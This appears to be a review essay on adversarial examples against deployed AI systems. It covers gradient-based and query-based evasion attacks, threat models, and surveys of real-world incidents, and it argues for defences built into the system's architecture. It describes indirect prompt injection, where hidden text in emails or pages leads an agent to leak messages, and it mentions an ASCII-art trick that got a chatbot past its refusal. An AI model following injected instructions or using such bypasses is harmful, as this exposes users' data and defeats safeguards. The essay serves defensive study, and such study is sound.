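# Adversarial examples as a threat to deployed AI systems: the evidence, and the case for defences in the system's architecture

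## What adversarial examples are, and how a model differs from a system

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has crafted to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or a specific output the attacker wants. The model may be a classifier, which assigns a label such as "panda" or "malware" to its input, or a language model, which responds to text with text. The attacker works only through the model's inputs and does not interfere with its training. Researchers call this an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training data.

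Research on adversarial examples began before neural networks made them famous. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled simple spam filters by altering the emails. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that image-recognition networks failed on pictures altered in ways the eye could hardly detect. A second group independently reached a similar method that year, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. That group worked mainly on malicious PDF files, and its paper now circulates in a later copy, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017).

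### The formal definition

Let x be an input, say a photograph, written out as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives it. The attacker looks for a second input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two inputs into a single number. The symbol ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. Researchers usually assume that f(x) was correct. As written, the attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and needs f(x′) = t. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem without a fixed budget. They chose a label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. In one set of their pictures, the model classified every altered image as an ostrich, whatever it showed.

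The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. Serban and colleagues list the three in common use for images: L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.03, which is just under 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of 3. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by either measure. Shifting every pixel is therefore a far smaller change than turning one pixel white by L∞, but three times as large by L2. A claim that a model resists "small" changes means little unless both the norm and the budget are specified.

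### Why small changes are enough

The same 10,000 pixels illustrate one possible source of the vulnerability. Suppose the classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "panda" if the total is above zero. The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.03.

An attacker who knows the weights can raise the score by increasing every pixel that has a positive weight and decreasing every pixel that has a negative one, or lower it by doing the opposite. Each pixel then moves the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 in the same direction, and 10,000 of these add up to 3.0. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03. The two changes are the same size by any of the three norms, but the attacker's has a hundred times the typical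 effect of the random one.

If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, a score of 1.5 means about 82% confidence in "panda". The random change leaves the confidence at 81 or 82%. The aimed change lowers the score to −1.5 and the confidence to 18%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In general, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25, which is a large budget, though people can still read the altered digits.

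Real networks are not linear, and whether near-linearity is the main cause of their weakness is a theoretical question. But experiments clearly show that aimed changes do far more damage than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Aimed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Testing a model with random noise therefore gives almost no information about how it will perform against an attacker.

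### How attackers find such inputs

An attacker can't tell just by looking at a deep network which pixels to brighten and which to darken, but can use the gradient to find out for small changes. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but it finds how the error depends on the weights and adjusts them to reduce it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

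The attacker then searches in a loop, computing the gradient, moving the input a short way in the direction it indicates, and pulling the input back to the nearest permitted point if the total change exceeds the budget. The loop ends when the label changes or progress stops. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the error for the desired label. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the procedure to a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Even this crude version made one network misread 89.4% of its test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

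Biggio and colleagues pointed out that such a search can also get stuck in a flat region far from any real data, where the attack fails although a better one exists. They added a term to the objective that pulls the search towards samples resembling legitimate files. A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, because the standard measure, robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget.

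Gradient search of this kind is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker might, for example, know the type of model and have similar data but lack the parameters. Attackers without gradients have two main methods.

One way is to query the model. If it returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A researcher with unrestricted access can easily make that many, but it may be difficult for an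 attacker whose account a company can suspend.

The other route is transfer, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on their own model and submits it to the target, hoping that both make the same mistake. Biggio and colleagues described how to improve the odds by collecting samples like those the target handles, recording the target's answers where available, and training the substitute model on those answers. Transfer works often enough to be a threat, but too unevenly for an attacker to rely on it. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples built on one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, while examples built on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise fooled neither network, even when it was larger than the adversarial changes.

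### The budget is a research convention

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources an attack requires. The norm budget specifies only what the attacker can do, and specifies it the same way for every application. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the literature on defences and inferred that well over fifty papers share one set of rules, in which the attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly and may change it by at most ε. They then looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and did not find a compelling one. They sort their own cases by what the attacker is free to submit.

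| What the attacker may submit | Cases in Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Only a change that no person can detect | No compelling case |
| Any change that preserves the particular content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that must pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
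| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Malware shows the mismatch most clearly. An attacker has no reason to keep a malicious file close to some original, because nobody compares the two. The only firm requirement is that the program still works, and the file format limits which changes are possible. Biggio and colleagues noted that an attacker can feasibly add content to a PDF but not remove it, so the mathematical constraint becomes that no feature's count may decrease. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF scanners, describes attacks under this constraint that evaded a linear detector by adding fewer than ten keywords.

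Attacks on cameras can also be plainly visible to people nearby. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, argues that visibility limits such attacks in practice, because people will notice a patch and remove it. That is right where somebody is watching and knows what to look for, but most passers-by would not recognise a sticker on a sign as an attack.

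The norms are also a poor approximation of human eyesight, though they were originally used for that purpose. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. A viewer would barely notice, but for most images the distance between the original and the shifted version is large by any of the usual norms.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens by defining adversarial examples in terms of very small distances. This is reasonable for research on how networks behave, since it gives every group the same measurable problem. For security, the results can at best show that a classifier is vulnerable. An image classifier that fails on changes of 0.03 per pixel will also fail against anyone free to make larger ones, but resisting changes that small is no evidence that it will resist a sticker or a cropped video. With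 software, even failure on small changes may not reveal a real vulnerability, because a small change to the list of numbers that represents a program may not correspond to any program that runs. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers in which attacks borrowed from image research produced impossible inputs.

### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, as text. Somebody who controls a web page, an email or a document that the model will process can therefore put instructions in it, and the model may follow them instead of the user's. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never interacts with the model, and the user is often the victim. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, who may, for instance, want an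 answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse to give.

Vassilev and colleagues classify indirect prompt injection under generative AI, separately from evasion attacks on classifiers, but there is a good case for treating it as an adversarial input too. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition, which they credit to Goodfellow and co-authors, that covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake" and does not mention size or distance. An injected email fits this definition because the attacker crafts the input, leaves the trained model unchanged, and gets the output they wanted. Following a written instruction is still a mistake if it came from someone without the authority to give it, and the wording alone does not establish who had that authority.

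This attack differs greatly from the image case. It is written in ordinary language, so a person can write one without gradients or any knowledge of machine learning, although researchers have also automated the search for effective wording. There is no original x to stay close to, so there is no ε. The attacker may still benefit from hiding the text from people, for example in a part of the page that a browser does not display, but hiding the instructions does not make them small.

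The consequences also differ, because many language models now work as agents that can use tools such as email, a browser or a code interpreter. A deceived image classifier produces a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues collect examples of what a deceived email agent could do, such as forwarding private messages to the attacker or sending the malicious text to everyone in the user's address book.

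### The model and the system around it

In none of these cases does the harm follow from the model's output alone. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academic and industry researchers, insist that a model is a single component of a machine-learning system. In simplified form the system is a pipeline:

input → preprocessing → model → decision rule → response

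In an invented mail filter, software unpacks each attachment (the input) and counts certain features (preprocessing), and the model returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the file is to be malicious. A decision rule then determines the response: the filter deletes files that score above 0.9, holds those between 0.2 and 0.9 for inspection, and delivers those below 0.2. If an attacker alters a malicious file so that its score drops from 0.97 to 0.40, a researcher who counts everything under 0.5 as "harmless" records a successful adversarial example. But the filter still holds the file for inspection, where the attack may well fail. Real pipelines are longer, and the model that researchers attacked inside Gmail's malware scanner was likewise one part of a larger system.

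An attacker may also succeed without deceiving the model. Gilmer and colleagues compare an elaborately altered stop sign with one that has been knocked over. Knocking a sign over takes no expertise and defeats every sign detector. Whether the car then crashes depends on how its control system handles a junction where it detects no sign. Its designers have to plan for that situation anyway, because signs do go missing.

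The usual terms for attacks, "white-box" and "black-box", describe what the attacker knows about the model. Apruzzese and colleagues object that this leaves out the rest of the system. They point to systems whose workings ordinary users cannot see. Someone who submits an input to such a system may not learn whether it had any effect, or may learn only after a long and unpredictable delay, when other components have also affected the outcome. Query attacks depend on quick, clear answers, which these systems do not give.

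The word "architecture" has two meanings in this literature. Network architecture is the arrangement of layers inside a model. Szegedy and colleagues compare network architectures when they report that adversarial examples carry over between networks with different numbers of layers. System architecture is the arrangement of the components around the model, including who may send the model inputs and what its outputs can trigger.

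Defences can likewise be divided into model-level and architectural ones. A model-level defence changes the training, weights, network architecture or input filtering to make the model's outputs correct under attack. A filter that removes noise from images is a model-level defence even though it sits outside the network, because its purpose is to make the label correct. An architectural defence limits the attack or its consequences even when the output is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe the architectural approach for language models, in which the developer assumes that a model exposed to malicious actors can and will produce malicious output, and designs the rest of the system accordingly. For example, an email agent might be unable to write to a new address without its user's consent, whatever text it had processed.

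## What surveys of the research literature establish

Thousands of papers describe attacks on machine-learning models, too many for anyone to read, so claims about the field usually rest on surveys. These come in two kinds. Catalogues sort the published attacks and defences by method, which establishes what researchers have done. Critical surveys use the same literature to assess whether anyone has a reason to use these attacks and whether they would work outside the laboratory.

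### Catalogues of attacks and defences

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a catalogue, as are the reviews by Kotyan and by Serban and colleagues. For predictive models, which classify or forecast instead of generating text or images, the NIST index lists fifteen types of attack. Two are evasion attacks, with one general entry and one for black-box attacks. Most of the others involve tampering with the training data or the model, or extracting private information. "Adversarial machine learning" is therefore a much wider subject than adversarial examples, and statistics about the whole field may not hold for adversarial examples alone.

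Evasion attacks alone have worked on nearly every kind of data. In speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner made recordings that sound almost the same as the originals but that the software transcribes as any text the attacker chooses. Attackers can fool video classifiers by altering a small number of frames. One chatbot withheld harmful information when a user typed a forbidden term but supplied it when the user drew the term out of keyboard characters. Researchers have also evaded models that work on financial tables. For images, they have found fixed patterns, each of which causes errors when added to most pictures and works on networks with different architectures. These varied results make it hard to attribute the weakness to one kind of data or one network design.

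Many proposed defences against adversarial examples have proved weaker than first reported. Vassilev and colleagues cite one paper that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defences. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had already counted eighteen proposals whose reported strength did not hold up in three follow-up papers. Often the defence had only hidden the gradient. Standard searches for adversarial examples then got stuck, but an attacker who approximated the gradient could still find inputs that the model got wrong.

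Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign of flawed evaluation that they call hardness inversion, in which a paper reports better results against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a model seems to resist white-box attacks better, the white-box attack used to test it probably got stuck before finding inputs that would fool the model.

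Vassilev and colleagues name three defences that have proved resilient. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, this yields a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated size limit alters the output. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check the model's output. The first two usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and adversarial training and formal verification need a great deal of computation.

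The taxonomy contains much less about actual attackers. Its summary says that researchers and others have demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions, with steadily increasing sophistication and impact. Its introduction mentions, in what sounds like a list of incidents, stop signs misread as speed limits and people in glasses misidentified "in high-security settings", but later pages attribute the road-sign stickers and the printed glasses to research teams. The fraudsters in its section on real-world evasion wore masks or wigs, or showed a face-verification service deepfakes and pictures of other people. Researchers produced its malware and spam-filter cases, and Vassilev and colleagues state that these did not lead to attacks in the wild.

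Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, searched earlier surveys for attacks that had occurred outside research. They found none documented in a survey of recommender systems and none marked as real in a survey of poisoning attacks.

### A count of 88 papers

Apruzzese and colleagues measured how close published research comes to deployed systems. They searched the 1,549 papers published at four leading computer-security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and picked out 131 candidates. After removing papers on neighbouring topics, such as training spread over many devices, they had 88 that proposed attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two of the researchers independently read each paper, answered twelve questions about it and compared their answers.

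| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Main focus on attacks, not defences | 72% |
| Evasion as the main type of attack | 52% |
| Only neural networks tested | 89% |
| Experiments on images | 63% |
| Experiments on malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experiments on a pipeline with more than a model in it | about 20% |
| Experiments on a real system | about 20% |
| No mention of costs | 27% |

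The 20% for real systems is generous, because Apruzzese and colleagues counted very popular public models with known practical uses, such as the object detector YOLO, as well as commercial products. Their list marks sixteen papers as meeting this standard. Eleven of the sixteen concern evasion, and four of those eleven used only openly published systems. Researchers therefore tried adversarial inputs on a closed, proprietary system in seven of the 88 papers. None of the sixteen involved a system whose workings and responses are hidden from ordinary users, such as a social network's spam defences.

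Some trends were encouraging. The share of papers that featured images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021. The share that measured the cost of an attack or defence in any way rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the two following years. However, the share that tested a whole pipeline did not rise.

The sample is narrow, which limits how far the percentages generalize. It excludes machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on perturbation budgets appears. Reviewers at security conferences probably care more about realistic attackers, so the share of papers that test real systems may be lower in the literature as a whole. The sample also ends in 2021, before language-model agents were widely used, so it has little bearing on indirect prompt injection.

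Apruzzese and colleagues did not try to calculate trends in the papers' assumptions about attackers, because the assumptions differed in every paper. The standard labels were little help because papers define them differently. In one paper, a "white-box" attacker knows the model, its parameters and its training data. In another, a "white-box" attacker knows the model but not the data, which a third paper calls "grey-box". A survey that added up the success rates of "black-box attacks" would therefore be combining results that rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

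Paper counts also reflect influences that are unrelated to how often criminals attack. One is what researchers find practical to study, and Gilmer and colleagues give the popularity of the norm budget as an example. Apruzzese and colleagues add that attack papers tend to be seen as more novel, and they suspect that tests on commercial systems are rare because permission is hard to get.

The figures are a poor guide to where the threats are. Only 5% of the papers ran experiments on malware, phishing or intrusion detection, although attackers have an obvious financial motive in those areas and have been at work there for decades. The shortage of tests on products mostly means that outsiders have not checked them, and does not suggest that they are safe.

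### The easier alternative

Critical surveys depend on an argument that Gilmer and colleagues set out at length in 2018. They start from the attacker's goal and ask whether the attacker would choose an adversarial example over methods that involve no machine learning. If another method is easier and more reliable, attackers will use it, and a model that resists adversarial examples will do little to stop them. Their best-known case is the knocked-over stop sign, and they apply the same test to other proposals from the defence literature.

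One proposed attack alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. A person can review the photograph, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can contest it, so the misreading would bring the case to human attention. Gilmer and colleagues point to clear sprays, sold to overexpose a plate in photographs, which would defeat the human reviewer too. Another proposed attack uses a cheque that a bank's machine reads as a larger amount than the one written on it. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the discrepancy, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would with a traditional forgery. At a guarded entrance, a good prosthetic disguise deceives both the camera and the guard, while printed glasses deceive only the camera.

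In each of these cases a person may check the machine's decision. An alteration that people don't notice then hurts the attacker, because the person checking sees the original content and can easily spot the machine's error.

Even an attacker who does need to fool the model may not have to make small, calculated changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to this, and a defence that reduces accuracy makes the attack easier.

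They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many attacks within its L∞ budget. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background of each image, without limiting the size of the change. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit produced an error after a median of six queries and required no access to the model's weights or training data.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissents from part of this in a separate subsection. His colleagues treat a model that makes more errors overall as easier to attack. He replies that the amount of error matters less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method, which he helped to devise, tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, yet it finds an error very often on an undefended model. A low error rate on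 ordinary data therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from an attacker who knows how to find its errors.

Goodfellow would weigh accuracy against robustness according to how often a system is likely to face an attacker. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a hardened model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

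The argument that attackers have easier alternatives is convincing for road signs, licence plates and cheques, but its strength depends on the application. Knocking over a sign affects one junction until somebody puts the sign back up. A method of disguising malware may work on many files and many victims, which can justify far more initial effort. The easiest attack can also change over time. Raff and colleagues, who are sceptical of most present-day threats, expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies secure everything except the models.

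Against language-model agents, targeting the model may already be an attacker's best option. Deceiving the model takes little effort, so there may be no easier alternative to indirect prompt injection.

### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues used the easier alternative as one of several tests in a review of attacks that others had presented as real. They count an event as real-world if it took place in a business, government or other organisation that did not want it to happen, and if the perpetrator acted with malicious intent. Most of their cases come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. They dropped entries for which they could find no other detailed account, and entries in which people carried out the attack without any automated method. They then added some prominent papers whose authors call their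 attacks practical. This left eight cases, which they assessed against six possible reasons for doubt:

- *Easier alternative:* the attacker would have to pass up a simpler way of reaching the same goal.
- *Goal not met:* the attack would not give a realistic attacker what they want.
- *Ordinary fix:* existing techniques outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
- *Academic setting:* researchers attacked a model on prepared data and ignored the rest of the system.
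- *No malice:* researchers simulated real conditions or attacked a real product, but it is unclear who else would want to.
- *Disclosed:* someone found the weakness and told the victim, who acted on it. An attacker would have the ability and a motive, but there may be no confirmed use.

| Case | What happened | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Malware got past the detector | Disclosed |
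| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Goal not met, academic setting, no malice |
| Face-recognition service | A misconfigured server exposed code and training data | Disclosed |
| Hat with a printed patch | The wearer escaped face recognition | Easier alternative, goal not met, academic setting |
| Proofpoint email filter | An attack built on a copied model transferred to the filter | Goal not met, disclosed |
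| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photos | Ordinary fix |
| Bing and Google | Google accused Bing of copying search results | None |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech passed off a false speaker | Goal not met, ordinary fix, academic setting |

Only five of these involve adversarial inputs. The translation, server and search cases concern copied or exposed information. The six reasons also differ in weight. There is little cause to fear an attack that would not achieve its goal, but an attack the defender could have prevented by ordinary means may still be real. A capable attacker would, by definition, have had reason to use any case in the "disclosed" category.

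Cylance's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the contents of the whitelist from the product. When they inserted text associated with the whitelist into malicious files, the detector classified the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues recognise this as a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, which researchers had described for spam filters in 2005.

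The rating of "disclosed" is fair, since nobody has shown that criminals used the method. But the case is strong evidence of a practical vulnerability, and Raff and colleagues accept that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. The software is sold to home users, so an attacker can buy a copy and study it at leisure. In the cost model that accompanies their review, Raff and colleagues class white-box evasion as impractical for the average company, except where customers can take the model apart. That exception covers any antivirus product that runs its detector on the customer's computer.

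Komkov and Petiushko printed a patch that stops a face-recognition system from identifying a person who wears it on a hat. Raff and colleagues object that the patch works much less well on models other than the one its designers used. They also expect such a conspicuous patch to draw attention to someone who wants to go unnoticed. To defend against it, they suggest adjusting the recognition threshold, cropping the image automatically or having a person crop out the patch.

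The poor transfer is a substantial objection because it comes from the experimenters' own measurements. The point about attention applies at a guarded door, but much less to a camera whose recordings a computer searches later. Raff and colleagues did not test the proposed remedies, and earlier defences have failed, which is a good reason not to assume that a new threshold or crop would survive an attacker who knew about it. The argument that there is an easier alternative is stronger, since an ordinary mask also hides a face and does not depend on which model the camera uses.

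A government tax office in China used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live person responding to the system, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. They took $77 million. Of the eight cases, this one most clearly meets the review's definition of a real attack, because it involved criminals, a victim and a large loss.

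Raff and colleagues nevertheless give "ordinary fix" as a reason for doubt, arguing that the office could have required fingerprints, or registered people in person and issued them with cryptographic keys. That is a sensible criticism of the office's design, but the threat is still real. The fraud is also weak evidence for hardening models against small perturbations, because the recogniser could correctly match the stolen face to its owner while the system failed to establish that the owner was there. Resistance to small pixel changes would not have corrected that failure.

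The ratings rest on the three authors' judgement, and other readers could reasonably rate the cases differently. In the translation case, they argue that a thief would have to repeat the attack for more than 5,000 language pairs, which assumes that the thief wants to copy the entire service rather than one valuable pair. They consider the Proofpoint bypass low-risk because other parts of the filter remained intact, and their source for this is Proofpoint's own response. Their summary table also lists the hat under poisoning and the speaker attack under inversion, although both deceive a trained model through its inputs.

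The way these eight cases were chosen also means they cannot show how common real attacks are. The selection rules exclude attacks carried out by hand, including the simple tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues found to be the usual methods in a sample of phishing pages. The added papers were included because they are well known, which is not evidence that they are typical. Victims may also never notice a successful evasion attack, in which case ATLAS will have no entry for it.

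## What theory says about the limits of robust models

Many defences have failed, but this does not prove that no defence can work. Theorists have looked for limits that hold for every classifier, whatever its design or training. Each proof makes assumptions about the data, so its result applies to photographs or software only to the extent that they fit those assumptions.

### A task where accuracy costs robustness

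Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +η for one label and −η for the other, where η is small. A single weak feature barely helps to predict the label. But with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of all the weak features falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

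An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that it looks like a sample from the other label. The theorem is that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, meaning its accuracy on ordinary inputs, has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 19%.

In 5 of every 100 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier that makes only one error per 100 inputs can follow the strong feature in at most one of those five conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in the 95 inputs whose strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so it follows the strong feature at most one time in five, which gives at most 19 correct answers. In the remaining 5 inputs, every feature now points to the wrong label.

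More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack, so the designer has to choose between accuracy and robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.2% to 79.6%. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but this benefit faded as the training set grew. The pattern is consistent with the theorem, but the training method could also explain it.

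### Fragile features in real images

The theorem can explain why robust models lose accuracy on real images only if those images contain something like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real images do. They define a non-robust feature as a pattern that helps to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

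In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an already trained network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these relabelled images alone, and it performed well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible content of the training images did not predict their labels, so the network must have learned from the small alterations. The alterations that produced the label "cat" must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

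This would explain why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained separately on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack on those patterns would fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets that kept only the robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts that ordinary training on these sets produced networks with good robustness.

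Later work narrowed the claim. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports Nakkiran's suggestion that some adversarial examples are plain bugs, caused by limited data, overfitting or wrong labels. It also cites evidence that fragile features help supervised classifiers but work poorly in self-supervised learning, where the training data have no labels, and when a model is moved to a new task. People can sometimes make sense of the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a machine would give and did better than chance on most of the adversarial images.

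The relabelling experiment is good evidence that networks use fragile patterns and that these patterns carry real information about the benchmark labels. It does not show whether a classifier could reach the same accuracy without them.

### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on standard image data. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label.

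| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Larger photographs of animals (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two distances leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker who stays within the budget cannot turn two images from different classes into the same image.

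Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists if any two classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If a picture of a cat is changed by less than r, it is still within r of the cats and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the bell curves in their task overlap, so no distance separates the two labels. The measurements suggest that the benchmark images are closer to the separated case. But the proof uses the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and a real designer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can't prove the underlying classes are separate, since close pairs may be too rare to appear in it.

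Their experiments point to learning as the obstacle. An adversarially trained network scored about 50 percentage points higher on attacked CIFAR-10 training images than on attacked test images. The resistance it learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

Two theorems are also evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier can draw a boundary of almost any shape. They compared a robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on ordinary inputs. For an attack budget ε, the distance between the two boundaries is at most of order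 √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. A small budget therefore moves the boundary only a little, although the narrow strip between the two boundaries can still hold many inputs if the classes crowd together there.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the number of examples must be enough to find, with high probability, a classifier nearly as good as the best one in a fixed family, whatever the distribution of the data. This is a worst-case comparison, and particular distributions can be much less favourable. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) reports that for one mixture of bell curves, robust learning needs more examples by a factor that grows with √d. The guarantee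 is also relative to the chosen family, so if no classifier in the family is robust, finding one nearly as good as the best achieves little.

### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Another group of theorems relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that is not too small. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier must decide whether a point in n dimensions comes from a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3.

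Under their theorem, if a model classifies a share q of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(q)/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the position on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the limit to only about 0.21.

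The proof uses the arrangement that puts errors as far as possible from the other points on the sphere, which is a single cap around a pole. In 500 dimensions, however, almost the whole surface lies near the equator, whichever pole is chosen, and even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator. Most points are therefore close to an error. One trained network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was only 0.18.

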